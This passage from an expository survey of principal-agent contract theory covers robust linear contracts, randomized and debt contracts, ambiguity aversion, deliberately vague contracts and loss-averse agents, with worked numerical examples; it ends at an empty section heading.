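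Carroll shows that a linear contract still gives the principal the best guarantee when the contract must also leave the agent some minimum payoff. The principal cannot improve the guarantee by offering a menu of contracts for agents with different options to choose from. If the parties dislike risk, the best contract is linear in their utilities rather than in money. The result still requires limited liability, because without it the principal could sell the agent the project.

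### When the agent also makes mistakes

The first step of Carroll's argument relies on the agent being rational, and so never accepting less than his assured payoff U. Suppose instead that the agent's payoff may fall short of the best available by up to δ. His average pay is then at least U − δ, and the other two steps still hold. The principal is therefore guaranteed (1 − α)/α × (U − δ), which is δ(1 − α)/α less than with a rational agent.

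At a share of 0.58, the guarantee falls by 0.73δ, so a margin of δ = 0.1 reduces it from 1.07 to 1.00. A fully informed principal may face a square-root loss, but that loss does not arise here because Carroll's contract already gives the agent a stake in the result.

The support-line proof also works with U − δ in place of U, so the best contract for an agent who makes small mistakes is still linear. The best share is the one Carroll's formula would give if every known action cost δ more. When δ is 0.1, the best share rises from 0.577 to 0.592, which improves the guarantee by only 0.002. Allowing for mistakes therefore lowers the guarantee by about 0.07 whether or not the principal adjusts the share.

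But the margin has to cover everything the agent gets wrong. If he has never thought of the action on which the principal bases her guarantee, he may fall short by much more than a small δ. The margin may also be too small for an agent who chooses worse from longer lists, because Carroll's model doesn't limit the number of unknown actions.

### When only the average rewards are known

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) studies a principal who knows the cost and average reward of each action the agent can take, but nothing else about the probabilities of the outcomes. It proves that a linear contract again maximizes her worst-case payoff.

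A linear contract that pays a share α of the reward costs αR on average for an action with average reward R, whatever probabilities produce that average. Under other contracts, the average payment can depend on those probabilities. Suppose that each action leads only to the lowest or the highest outcome, in proportions that match its average reward. The payments for outcomes in between then never matter, so any such contract works exactly like a straight line drawn between its payments for the two extremes. The straight-line contract earns the principal the same under any other probabilities with the same averages, so the original contract's worst case cannot be better than the straight-line contract's.

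If ordinary effort in the running example led to the top outcome with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, the agent would prefer it under the contract (0, 0, 3), and the principal would get 2.29. Shares of 1/4 and 1/2 would still earn her 3. Not knowing the probabilities therefore lowers her payoff by 0.5 compared with the optimal contract, whereas not knowing the actions lowers her guaranteed payoff to 1.07.

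*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, April 2026) extends this result to an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, each with its own measure of performance. The best worst-case contract pays a fixed rate on each measure. The argument about the lowest and highest outcomes fails here because combinations of several measures have no natural lowest and highest point. Zuo instead considers the most that the agent could expect to earn from each division of effort under any probabilities with the right averages, and finds the division for which this amount exceeds the agent's cost by the most. A contract with fixed rates can induce that division while paying at least as much as the original contract for every result.

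Zuo's result also covers several principals who share one agent. For any set of contracts, there are linear contracts that improve each principal's worst case. In a team whose members also plan for the worst-case probabilities, even one nonlinear contract leads everyone to stop working in the only equilibrium.

### How much a linear contract can cost

A guarantee provides little information about how much the principal gives up by using a linear contract when her information is complete. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also bounded this loss, showing that with *n* actions, the optimal contract never earns more than *n* times as much as the best linear one.

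The proof tracks the agent's choice of action as his share rises from 0 to 1. Each time he switches actions, the surplus increases. He is indifferent between the two actions when he switches, so the principal gets the whole increase, and her payoff after the switch is at least that large. At a share of 1 he takes the action with the largest surplus. If the surplus he produces without any pay counts as the first increase, the increases add up to the largest surplus, and there are at most *n* of them. At least one increase is therefore at least 1/*n* of the largest surplus, and the principal earns at least that much at the corresponding share. In the running example, the increases are 3 at a share of 1/4 and 1 at a share of 1/2. The bound guarantees the principal at least 4/3, and she gets 3.

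Some cases come arbitrarily close to the bound. Suppose the agent can produce 1 for free, 10 at a cost of 8.1, or 100 at a cost of 97.2, each with certainty. He needs a share of 0.9 to produce 10 and 0.99 to produce 100. At the smallest share that gets each output, the principal keeps 1. If she instead pays 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing for anything else, she keeps 2.8. As the gaps between the rewards widen, the amount she keeps under this second contract approaches 3, the number of actions.

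Such cases are extreme, since almost the whole reward goes to cover the agent's costs. Dütting and colleagues also bound the loss by the spread of the average rewards and by the spread of the costs, and both bounds grow only with the logarithm of the spread. A linear contract can therefore be far from optimal only if there are many actions and both the average rewards and the costs vary widely. Having few outcomes does not limit the loss in the same way, since with three or more outcomes the ratio has no upper limit unless something else limits it.

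The principal accepts this loss in exchange for a contract that makes sense to the agent. In one example from the same paper, with six possible rewards between 1 and 5.2, the optimal contract instead pays about 3.93 for a reward of 5 and nothing for a reward of 5.2, so a salesperson working under it could earn more by cancelling an order.

### Drawing the contract at random

Carroll noticed that a principal might improve her guarantee by choosing her contract at random, but left the problem open. In *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, Kambhampati (2022) proved that randomizing improves the guarantee whenever the best single contract pays the agent a positive share. The principal tosses a coin to choose between that share and a slightly lower one, and shows the agent the result before he acts.

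In the running example, suppose the coin chooses between shares of 0.58 and 0.48. If the share is always 0.58, the worst unknown action for the principal is free and has an average reward of 2.54. If it is always 0.48, the worst one is also free and has an average reward of 1.91. But the agent has the same actions whichever way the coin falls. If he has both of these, he prefers the one with the higher reward under either share, because both are free. The lower share therefore saves the principal money without reducing what he produces, and her guarantee rises from 1.07 with 0.58 alone to 1.20 with the coin.

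This result threatened Carroll's explanation of linear pay, because the best random contract might have consisted of complicated contracts. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, showed that it does not. Any lottery over contracts has a counterpart over linear contracts that guarantees at least as much. They also found the best lottery. If U(α) is the agent's assured payoff at a share of α, the best guarantee is the largest value of

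U(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

In the running example, the lottery guarantees the principal 1.83. The principal draws a share between 0 and about 0.70, and the probability that the share is at most α is ln(1 − α)/ln(0.30). A lottery can multiply the guarantee by an arbitrarily large factor, and the factor is greatest when the known action is barely worth its cost.

The best lottery improves the principal's guarantee, but if the agent has only the known actions, it earns her 1.83 on average, exactly that guarantee, while a fixed share of 0.58 earns her 2.54. About a quarter of the time, she draws a share below 1/4, which is too low to make any known action worthwhile for the agent.

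Drawing the agent's share at random helps the principal if the agent's options are fixed before the draw, as a particular worker's skills are. If she instead fears that the worst will happen whatever share she draws, she is back in Carroll's model and gains nothing from the lottery. Kambhampati and colleagues find it more reasonable to assume the options are already fixed when she draws the share just before presenting the contract. The agent sees an ordinary percentage and doesn't need to know that she drew it at random.

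### Agents who search

In Carroll's model the agent makes one choice, but an inventor or a researcher usually tries one idea, looks at the result and decides whether to try another. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, changed only this feature of the model and found a different best contract. Each project costs something to investigate and yields a prize of uncertain size. The agent may investigate as many projects as he likes and then hands over one prize. The principal knows one of the agent's projects and cannot observe his search.

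The best contract is now a debt contract, under which the principal keeps output up to a fixed level and the agent keeps the rest. Suppose the known project is hard work from the running example, which costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best debt level r makes the agent's expected pay equal to his cost, so 5/6 × (7 − r) = 2 and r = 4.6. He receives 2.4 for a prize of 7 and nothing for a prize of 1.

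If the known project is the agent's only one, his average pay just covers his cost and the principal gets the whole surplus of 4. If he has others, he will give up on the known project only when he already holds a prize above 4.6, and then she gets 4.6. The contract therefore guarantees her 4, and no contract could guarantee more, because the known project may be his only one.

The best linear contract guarantees only 1.20 here. The agent may have a project that yields a sure prize of about 2.9 at no cost, and his share of that prize is enough to make him stop searching. Durandard and colleagues attribute the difference to the risk the principal faces. A searching agent may settle too early for something safe and mediocre, and a debt contract makes mediocre prizes worthless to him. In Carroll's model, the risk is that the agent takes a costless action that rarely produces a good result. The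 same debt contract guarantees nothing there, because it leaves the agent with no payoff from the known action.

With the rewards of the running example, the debt contract is (0, 0, 2.4), which pays the agent only for the top outcome. This form is optimal in the classical theory, where the principal knows everything, but Carroll's theorem rules it out.

The model behind the debt contract also assumes that the agent searches by an optimal rule that Martin Weitzman derived in 1979, which requires him to rank all his projects by a calculated index. The contract leaves him only just willing to investigate the known project, as optimal contracts do, so a small mistake or a tie broken the wrong way could stop him. Durandard and colleagues deal with ties by giving him a tiny share of every prize and lowering the debt slightly. If the principal knows several projects, they can no longer give a general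 formula for the best contract, but it still includes some debt.

Linear contracts do better when the principal is the one who explores. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu 2022), the principal hires two agents in turn and observes what the first one did before she writes the second contract. Linear contracts in both periods are optimal whether the second agent's options are unrelated to the first agent's, include all of them and perhaps more, or are exactly the same. With identical options, a nonlinear first contract can make a nonlinear second one worthwhile, but she does at least as well by starting with a linear one.

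### How pessimistic the worst case is

The best contract is still linear when the principal knows the least that any given average reward can cost the agent, provided this minimum rises ever more steeply with the reward. Carroll shows this in response to what he calls an immediate criticism of the basic model, that its criterion prepares the principal for a worst case that will rarely occur. In the running example, the worst case is an agent who can produce an average reward of 2.54 at no cost, although every useful action the principal knows about costs him something.

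Such knowledge can raise the principal's guarantee a lot. If no action with an average reward of R can cost the agent less than R²/18, a share of 2/3 leaves him better off working hard than taking any other possible action. The principal's guarantee then rises from 1.07 to 2, the same amount she earns at that share when there are no unknown actions.

Carroll also points out that the results are the same if the principal believes the agent has at most one unknown action, as long as it could be any action. They change if she believes that every unknown action resembles a known one. Carroll and Meng's remedy for that milder doubt is to refund a small share of profit to the agent.

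Another weakness is the criterion itself, which ranks contracts only by their worst case. A share of 0.51 guarantees 1.02 and earns 2.94 if there are no unknown actions. The share that maximizes the guarantee, 0.58, guarantees 1.07 but earns 2.54 if there are no unknown actions. Few people would give up 0.40 in the ordinary case to gain 0.05 in the worst one. The theorem therefore supports using some percentage contract much better than it supports any particular percentage. Carroll suggests that people who write contracts cannot solve their problem exactly and, much like Simon's satisficers, settle for a contract that performs reasonably well in a range of approximate models. He does not insist that they literally maximize a guarantee.

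### A principal who understands less than her agent

Models that pair a boundedly rational principal with a perfectly rational agent are hard to find. This gap matters to anyone who hires an expert, and people worried about delegating work to highly capable AI systems have turned to agency theory. In their introduction for computer scientists, Dütting and colleagues write that one of the new problems for contract design is that AI agents can choose from vast and changing sets of actions.

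In Carroll's theorem, the principal knows less than her agent, but her guarantee holds however many options he has and however ingenious they are, so his greater knowledge does not by itself lower it. The theorem still requires her to reason perfectly about the little she knows and to be right about it. If hard work costs the agent 2.1 and she believes it costs 2, his assured payoff is 0.1 lower than she thinks, and at a share of 0.58 her guarantee falls by 0.07. A mistake of the same size by the agent has exactly the same effect.

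Benefits that the agent can get outside the contract work in the same way. If some unknown action could give him up to *b* in benefits besides his pay, he might accept *b* less in pay, and the guarantee falls by *b*(1 − α)/α. At a share of 0.58, the guarantee disappears when *b* reaches 1.46. A higher share would restore some of it, but once *b* reaches 4, which is the whole surplus from hard work, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable for cases where the agent might be able to steal the output.

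The theorem also assumes that the principal knows how much the result is worth to her. The guarantee comes from a fixed relation between what she pays and what she keeps, which fails if the agent can change the measured value without producing the reward. Suppose he finds a free way to make a worthless result look like one worth 7. At a share of 0.58, the contract pays him about 4.04, all of which the principal loses.

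## Models of risk and ambiguity that no one can remove

Some uncertainty remains even when the agent never errs and the principal knows everything the agent can do. A farmer who works hard can still lose the crop to hail, and pay that depends on the crop makes him bear part of that loss. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe pay as serving two purposes, allocating risk and rewarding work, which conflict when the agent is risk averse.

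### The price of risk

In the standard model of this conflict, the agent chooses effort e, which costs him c·e²/2. Output is e plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². He receives a base payment and a share α of output, and there is no limited liability, so he may have to pay when output is negative.

If his utility is exponential, uncertain pay is worth its average to him minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures how much he dislikes risk. A share α gives his pay a variance of α²σ², so his payoff is

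base + αe − c·e²/2 − r·α²σ²/2.

1. More effort helps him until its marginal cost, ce, equals his share, so he chooses e = α/c.
2. The principal sets the base just high enough for him to accept. She then keeps the whole surplus, which is output minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk: α/c − α²/(2c) − r·α²σ²/2.
3. This is largest when 1/c − α/c − r·ασ² = 0, so the best share is α = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

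With r, c and σ² all equal to 1, the surplus is α − α² and the best share is 1/2. The agent exerts effort 0.5 and receives 0.25 on average. Half of this covers his cost of effort and half compensates him for risk. The principal keeps 0.25.

A principal who ignores risk sets r to zero in the formula and gives the agent a share of 1. His effort doubles and output rises to 1, but effort and risk each cost 0.5, so the surplus is 0. She might try to sell him the project for 0.5, its value to a risk-neutral agent, but he refuses because it is worth nothing to him.

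The agent here is fully rational. His dislike of risk is a preference, like his dislike of work, and he knows the variance, weighs it correctly and chooses the effort that suits him best. Classical theory predicts that the surplus of 0.25 will be lower than the 0.5 the principal could earn if she saw his effort and paid a fixed wage for it. The loss from a share of 1 comes from her misjudging his preferences.

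Small misjudgments by the principal lower her payoff only slightly. With these numbers, a share that is wrong by d reduces it by d², so shares of 0.4 and 0.6 both yield 0.24 instead of 0.25. Mistakes by the agent hurt her more. If he settles for a payoff 0.01 below his best, his effort may be 0.14 too low, and she loses half of that, 0.07. As in the models without risk, her loss from a small mistake by the agent grows with the square root of the payoff he gives up.

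The derivation assumed a linear contract, but Mirrlees's example of rare, severe penalties shows that linear pay is not the best choice when the agent acts only once. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, justified linear pay for an agent who acts continually and can watch his results accumulate. Such an agent can exploit a complicated contract, for instance by slacking once he is clear of the penalty. A constant share gives him the same incentive every day, which Holmström (2018) gives in his Nobel slides as the reason commissions resist gaming. The proof depends on exponential utility, an effort cost in money, normal noise and continuous time, as Edmans and Gabaix explain in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*. Exponential utility matters because it means the agent's past earnings do not change his attitude to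 further risk.

The formula implies that firms should give weaker incentives where results are noisier, which researchers can check against pay records.

### When the odds are unknown

The formula requires knowing σ². Often nobody does, and people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Daniel Ellsberg showed this in 1961 with two urns, one holding red and black balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single estimate of the second urn's proportions can explain this preference.

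Economists have two main ways to model agents who face ambiguity. With max-min preferences, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized, the agent has a set of possible probabilities for each action. He values each action by the probabilities in its set that are worst for him, then picks the action with the highest value. With incomplete preferences, which Truman Bewley introduced in 1986, he has the same sets but ranks one option above another only if it is better under every probability he considers possible. Otherwise he cannot compare them.

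For a max-min agent, the effect depends on which actions are ambiguous. Suppose that in the running example he thinks his chance of the top outcome may be up to 0.1 higher or lower than the true figure, both for ordinary effort and for hard work. Under the contract (0, 0, 3), both actions are now worth 0.2 to him instead of 0.5. He is still indifferent between them, so the contract works as before and the principal keeps 3.5.

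If only hard work is ambiguous, the old contract no longer induces it. With an ambiguity of 0.05 either way, the principal must raise the top payment to 3.53 to get hard work, and she keeps 3.06. If the ambiguity exceeds about 0.056, she does better to settle for ordinary effort, which earns her 3.

Ambiguity about ordinary effort helps the principal. If the agent knows the chance of success from hard work but thinks the chance from ordinary effort might be as low as 5/12, a top payment of 2.4 is enough to induce hard work. That payment only just covers the agent's cost of hard work, so the principal takes the whole surplus of 4.

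An agent with incomplete preferences is harder to motivate than a max-min agent, because hard work must beat ordinary effort under every combination of forecasts. Dumav and Khan (2018) show in *Moral Hazard with Non-Additive Uncertainty* that no contract can induce a max-min agent to take a harder action if every forecast he considers possible for some easier action is also possible for the harder one. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, no contract can do so when the two actions share even one forecast.

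### Why the agent's doubts lead to bonuses

Rigotti (2001), in *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model*, avoids this problem with Bewley's inertia assumption. The agent leaves his current situation, which here is whatever he would do without the contract, only for something better under every belief he holds. To get hard work, the principal must therefore make it better than refusing the contract under every belief, and need only ensure that ordinary effort is not.

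Rigotti drops limited liability, so in the running example the principal could take the whole surplus if the agent knew the odds. An ambiguity of 0.1 about both actions has these effects:

| Agent | Pay for middle outcome | Pay for top outcome | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Ambiguity, with inertia | −0.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Ambiguity, without inertia | −3.5 | 4 | 3.25 |

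With inertia, the gap between the payments stays at 3 and the base rises. Without inertia, the gap widens to 7.5. More ambiguity does not weaken incentives in either case, whereas more risk does.

Rigotti's main result is that, under his conditions, the best contract has only two wages, a flat payment and a bonus, even when many outcomes are possible. The argument is easiest to follow if the contract is treated as a series of steps, each of which adds to the pay.

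1. For each step, the agent plans for the lowest probability of reaching it that he considers possible. The principal, who is more confident, pays according to her own higher estimate. The difference between the two probabilities, times the size of the step, is a premium that she pays for his doubts.
2. Each step also provides some incentive, which equals its size times the difference that hard work makes to his lowest probability of reaching it.
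3. The premium and the incentive both grow in proportion to the step. So she puts all the extra pay on the step with the lowest premium per unit of incentive.

The running example has only one step. Its premium is 0.1 per unit of pay and its incentive is 1/3, so a step of 3 costs her 0.3 in premium, the difference between 4 and 3.7. If effort affects the probability of an event whose odds the agent knows exactly, the premium for that event is zero, and the contract should depend on that event alone.

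*Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2011) proves that when the agent faces Knightian uncertainty, a flat payment plus a bonus is the unique optimal contract, even if the agent is also slightly risk averse. The informativeness principle fails here because all outcomes on the same side of the bonus threshold earn the same wage, and evidence of effort affects only where the threshold is set.

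Selling the project no longer works either, even though the agent is risk neutral and has unlimited wealth. With an ambiguity of 0.1, he values the project at its worst case under hard work, which is 5.4 − 2 = 3.4. The principal can earn 3.7 by keeping it and hiring him, so no price is acceptable to both. Rigotti develops this into a theory of the firm that goes back to Frank Knight, in which people who face less ambiguity become owners and the others work for them.

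Much of this depends on inertia, which Rigotti calls somewhat arbitrary. To support it, he cites a nine-year sample of investors in which almost half never changed their portfolios, although returns shifted drastically. The sample is evidence that people stick to what they have, but weaker evidence that a worker who has accepted a job will rule out slacking because he cannot compare it with never having taken the job.

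### When both sides are unsure

The bonus result assumes that the principal is more confident than the agent. Dumav and Khan (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, study the opposite case, in which the agent's information is at least as precise as the principal's, as when the principal hires an expert. Both parties know the list of actions but not the exact odds, and both judge by the worst case.

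The principal and the agent may then have different worst cases. Under a contract that pays a bonus above a sales target, the agent fears results just below the target, while the principal may fear results just above it, where she pays the bonus for little extra output. Under a contract that pays the agent a share α of output, low output is bad for both, so their worst cases coincide. The principal is then guaranteed at least (1 − α)/α times the agent's own guaranteed payoff, the relation Carroll used for unknown actions.

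The best share is again √(c/R), with R now the worst-case average reward. Ambiguity lowers R and so raises the share, whereas risk lowers the share in the earlier formula. In the running example, an ambiguity of 0.1 about hard work raises the share from 0.58 to 0.61.

Dumav and Khan go further and state that some linear contract is always optimal in this setting. That is false when the imprecision is small. Suppose low effort is free and yields between 1 and 1.1. High effort costs 0.5 and yields 4 with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and otherwise nothing. A bonus of about 1.11 for an output of 4 covers the agent's cost even in the worst case and guarantees the principal 1.3. A percentage contract must give the agent a share of 0.625 to get high effort, which guarantees her only 0.675, so her best percentage is zero, which guarantees 1. The error in the proof is that it replaces the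 bonus with a straight line without accounting for the possibility that the agent then prefers an action that pays him less but also costs him less.

Linear contracts do give the best guarantee under the wider ignorance that Carroll assumed. Their advantage in aligning fears also explains why nobody works under nonlinear pay in Zuo's team model, where every member's effort is essential. Nonlinear contracts make a member's expected pay depend on odds that nobody knows, and the outcome is certain only when nobody works.

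### Ambiguity on purpose

A principal who faces an ambiguity-averse agent has a reason to write an unclear contract. Builders promise "superior materials", and universities promote people for "excellence". In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) study what a principal can gain from deliberate vagueness.

In one model, the principal commits to a set of payment rules and does not tell the agent which one will apply. The agent values each action by the rule that pays him least for it. Every rule in the set must cost the principal the same if the agent does what she wants, since otherwise he would expect her to use the cheapest. This requirement does not reduce her profit.

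In one of their examples, success is worth 2 to the principal and can take two forms, A and B. The agent has four options:

- he can do nothing, at no cost;
- he can work on A only, at a cost of 0.25, and succeed half the time;
- he can work on B only, on the same terms;
- he can work on both, at a cost of 0.75, and always succeed, with A and B equally likely.

The best single contract pays 1 for either form of success. Working on both tasks then leaves the agent 0.25, the same as working on one, and the principal keeps 1 if he works on both. She can instead announce two rules, one paying 1.5 only for A and the other 1.5 only for B, without saying which will apply. If he works only on A, he fears that the rule for B will apply and expects nothing. If he works on both, either rule pays him 0.75 on average, which covers his cost, and the principal keeps 1.25.

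The principal never needs a rule that pays for more than one outcome. For any shortcut the agent might take, there is an outcome whose probability falls by the largest proportion when the agent takes the shortcut instead of the intended action. Paying only for that outcome makes the shortcut as unattractive as possible for a given average payment. With *n* actions and *m* outcomes, the principal needs at most *n* − 1 or *m* rules, whichever is smaller.

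If costlier actions always make better outcomes relatively more likely, two payment rules are enough. One pays only for the best outcome that the intended action can produce, which deters the agent from slacking. The other pays only for the worst outcome that action can produce, which deters him from doing more than the principal wants. The running example has this property, but ambiguity does not help the principal there, because hard work is the costliest action and the single payment for the top outcome already deters slacking as cheaply as possible.

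In other cases, a set of rules can earn the principal up to *n* − 1 times as much as the best single contract if no outcome loses her money, and there is no upper limit if some outcomes do. She can also induce more actions. No single contract can induce an action if a mixture of other actions gives the same outcomes at a lower cost to the agent, but a set of rules fails only if one other action does so on its own. The agent can also gain from ambiguity. In another example, the principal's payoff rises from 3 to 4 and the agent's from 0 to 0.2, because ambiguity lets her afford to induce a more productive action.

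Dütting and colleagues prove that a principal limited to a given family of contracts can never gain from ambiguity if and only if, for any two contracts in the family, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. An agent offered an ambiguous set of such contracts treats it as if it contained only the lowest-paying one. Contracts that pay only a percentage of the reward have this property when rewards are not negative, but the family that combines any base with any share does not. For example, a base of 1 plus a quarter of the reward pays more than a contract for half the reward when the reward is below 4, and less when it is above 4. Plain commissions therefore protect the agent from the principal's use of ambiguity, which is a reason to use them that is unrelated to the principal's ignorance.

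The agent can also protect himself by tossing a coin. In the example, he could work on A if it lands heads and on B if it lands tails. Either rule then pays him 0.375 on average at a cost of 0.25, so he nets 0.125 instead of the zero he gets from working on both. Dütting and colleagues show that if the agent can randomize, a single contract can always give both parties the same payoffs as the set of rules. Howard Raiffa had made the same point about Ellsberg's urns. If you toss a coin to choose the color you bet on, you win half the time whatever the urn contains.

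The principal's gain therefore depends on the agent being ambiguity averse. A fully rational agent who considers the two rules equally likely also works on only one form of success, and the principal then keeps 0.625, when she could have had 1 from the plain contract.

The principal must also fix the rule before she knows the result. If she could wait, she would choose whichever rule pays nothing for that result, and an agent who foresaw this would not work. Many vague contracts, including promotion standards, can in practice be interpreted after the result is known, so the model fits them only if someone other than the principal interprets them or if she has a reputation to protect.

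### Vague contracts with few meanings

A contract with a separate possible payment rule for each of the agent's alternatives would be hard to write. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) limits the principal to *k* rules, so she divides the alternatives into *k* groups and uses one rule against each. For each group, she finds the cheapest ordinary contract that would work if the agent's only alternatives were those in the group. She then adds a flat amount to each of the cheaper contracts so that all of them cost the same.

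In their example with four actions, the principal earns 1 from the best single contract, 10/9 from two rules and 4/3 from three. The loss from being one rule short can be much larger. The best contract with *k* rules always earns at least 1/(*n* − *k*) of what an unlimited set would, so with one rule fewer than *n* − 1 the principal earns at least half, and in some cases exactly half.

Finding the best grouping is easy when *k* is 1 or close to *n* − 1, since there are few ways to divide the alternatives. In between, the problem is generally NP-hard. When *k* is around a third of *n*, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than three quarters of the best payoff unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. The best moderately vague contract is therefore harder to compute than the best clear or completely vague one.

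### Which classical results need known odds

The two-step method of Grossman and Hart still works with an ambiguity-averse agent as long as the principal knows which probabilities the agent considers possible. Rigotti uses it and changes only the constraints. In Dumav and Khan's setting, the principal knows only that the agent's information is better than hers, so she cannot always predict his action, and the method no longer works.

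Mirrlees's rare, severe penalty depends most heavily on known odds. If the agent allows for even a small extra chance of disaster regardless of what he does, the principal must compensate him for it, and the compensation grows without limit as the penalty gets harsher.

| Classical result | Agent knows the odds | Agent faces ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Pay should reflect every informative signal | Holds if he is risk averse | Fails when two wages are optimal |
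| More uncertainty calls for weaker incentives | Holds in the linear model | Fails when all actions are equally ambiguous: incentives stay the same or get stronger |
| Selling the project solves the problem if he is risk neutral and wealthy | Holds | Fails with inertia |
| Severe, rare penalties come close to the ideal | Holds with normal noise and unlimited penalties | Fails |
| One clear contract does as well as a set of rules | Holds | Fails if he is a max-min agent, unless he can randomize |

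## Models of agents who dislike losses more than they like gains

Loss aversion, like ambiguity, can reduce the best contract to two wages, even when both parties know the probabilities. A loss-averse agent compares his pay with a reference point, and falling short of it hurts him more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases him.

The theory has to specify where the reference point comes from. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) set it equal to the person's rational expectations. An agent who expects a bonus and doesn't get it therefore feels a loss, even if he earns more than he did last year. As in the classical model, he knows the odds and chooses the effort that suits him best, but he also takes the risk of disappointment into account.

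### What disappointment costs

Kőszegi gives a simple version with two parameters. If the wage is w and the reference point is r, the agent's utility is

- w + η(w − r) if w is at least r;
- w + ηλ(w − r) if w is below r.

The parameter η is the weight the agent puts on gains relative to money itself, and λ > 1 is how many times more heavily he weighs losses than gains. With η = 1 and λ = 2, a wage 10 above the reference point adds 10 to his utility on top of the money, and a wage 10 below it subtracts 20 on top of the lost money.

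An agent with an uncertain wage expects a range of amounts, so he compares what he gets with each amount he might have got, weighted by its probability. Suppose he receives a bonus D with probability P.

1. If he gets the bonus, he compares it with the chance 1 − P of missing it and feels a gain of η(1 − P)D.
2. If he misses it, he compares that with the chance P of getting it and feels a loss of ηλPD.
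3. The gain occurs with probability P and the loss with probability 1 − P. On average, he therefore loses η(λ − 1)P(1 − P)D.

The principal must compensate the agent for this average loss, called the loss premium. Below, k stands for η(λ − 1), the strength of the agent's loss aversion.

The loss premium grows in proportion to the bonus, whereas the premium for ordinary risk aversion grows with its square. If k is 1, the principal pays a loss premium of 0.25 for a 50% chance of a bonus of 1, and 0.025 if the bonus is 0.1. In the earlier model of risk, with r equal to 1, the premiums are 0.125 and 0.00125. A small difference in pay therefore costs the principal almost nothing extra when the agent is risk averse, but not when he is loss averse.

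### Three levels of output, two wages

Kőszegi illustrates the consequence with an agent who chooses between low and high effort.

| | Low output | Medium output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| High effort | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose the principal wants high effort, which costs the agent 1 more than low effort. There is no limited liability, so she sets the base wage just high enough for him to accept. Her average wage bill is then the sum of his outside option, his effort cost and any premium, and only the premium depends on the form of the contract.

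A classical risk-averse agent gets three different wages. Medium output is equally likely under both effort levels, so it provides no evidence about effort, and the wage for it falls between the other two. If his utility is logarithmic and the extra effort lowers it by 0.1, the wages could be 85, 100 and 115.

For a loss-averse agent with k = 1, the principal could pay a bonus D for medium output or better. The agent gets it with probability 2/3 if he works hard and 1/3 if he does not. P(1 − P) is 2/9 in both cases, so his expected disappointment is the same and does not affect his choice of effort. Working hard raises his expected pay by D/3, so D must be 3, and the premium is 2/9 × 3 = 0.67.

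She could instead pay a bonus D only for high output. If he slacks, he has no chance of getting it and is never disappointed. If he works hard, he gets it with probability 1/3 and expects to lose 2D/9 through disappointment. Working hard gains him only D/3 − 2D/9 = D/9, so the bonus must be 9 and the premium is 2.

| Contract | Gap between lowest and highest wage | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for medium or high output | 3 | 0.67 |
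| Two equal steps, one at medium and one at high output | 4.5 | 1 |
| Bonus for high output only | 9 | 2 |

Mixing the two bonuses does not help. Each unit of pay that starts at high output adds the same premium as one that starts at medium output, but only a third as much incentive. The principal therefore gives all the extra pay for medium output or better.

The informativeness principle fails here. High output occurs only when the agent works hard, yet he earns no more for it than for medium output, which can occur whether or not he works hard.

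The optimal contract has two wages however weak the loss aversion is, but when the agent is only mildly loss-averse, a three-wage contract costs the principal almost no more. With k = 0.1, the premium is 0.067 for a bonus paid for medium output or better and 0.069 for two equal wage steps.

### The general result

Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (*Binary Payment Schemes*, 2010) proved that a contract with only two wage levels is optimal however many levels of performance the principal can distinguish. They assume that the agent's utility from money is linear, that his loss aversion is not too strong and that his effort costs satisfy a technical condition.

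The proof resembles Rigotti's for an agent who faces ambiguity, but it uses a loss premium instead of a premium for the agent's doubts. The principal again puts all the extra pay on the step with the lowest premium per unit of incentive. Widening an existing step makes a possible disappointment larger, but adding a new step also makes disappointment more likely.

The principal still has to decide which results earn the bonus. An earlier version of the paper, *The Optimality of Simple Contracts* (2008), compares this to packing a knapsack with items of different sizes and values, a problem with no simple general solution. The bonus is paid either only for results that are evidence of effort, or for all of those and perhaps some that are slight evidence against effort. If each individual result is unlikely, the agent gets the bonus for any result whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff, and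 stronger evidence of effort does not increase the bonus.

Loss aversion can also strengthen incentives. If the agent is more likely than not to get the bonus, extra effort makes disappointment less likely, so a smaller bonus may be enough. Herweg and colleagues show that the principal's total cost still rises with loss aversion, assuming no limited liability.

With limited liability, the principal can gain from the agent's dislike of losses. Under the contract (0, 0, 3) from the running example, an agent with k = 1 expects to lose 0.42 through disappointment if he works hard and 0.75 if he makes an ordinary effort. His payoffs are then 0.08 from hard work, −0.25 from ordinary effort and 0 from doing nothing. He now strictly prefers hard work, and the principal still gets 3.5. The best redesigned contract is about (0, 0.44, 2.69), which leaves her 3.69. Part of the 0.5 that limited liability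 used to leave the agent now covers his disappointment, and she keeps the rest. The old contract leaves little room for error, though, because the agent does nothing and she gets 0 if k exceeds 1.2.

### Where the bonus result is fragile

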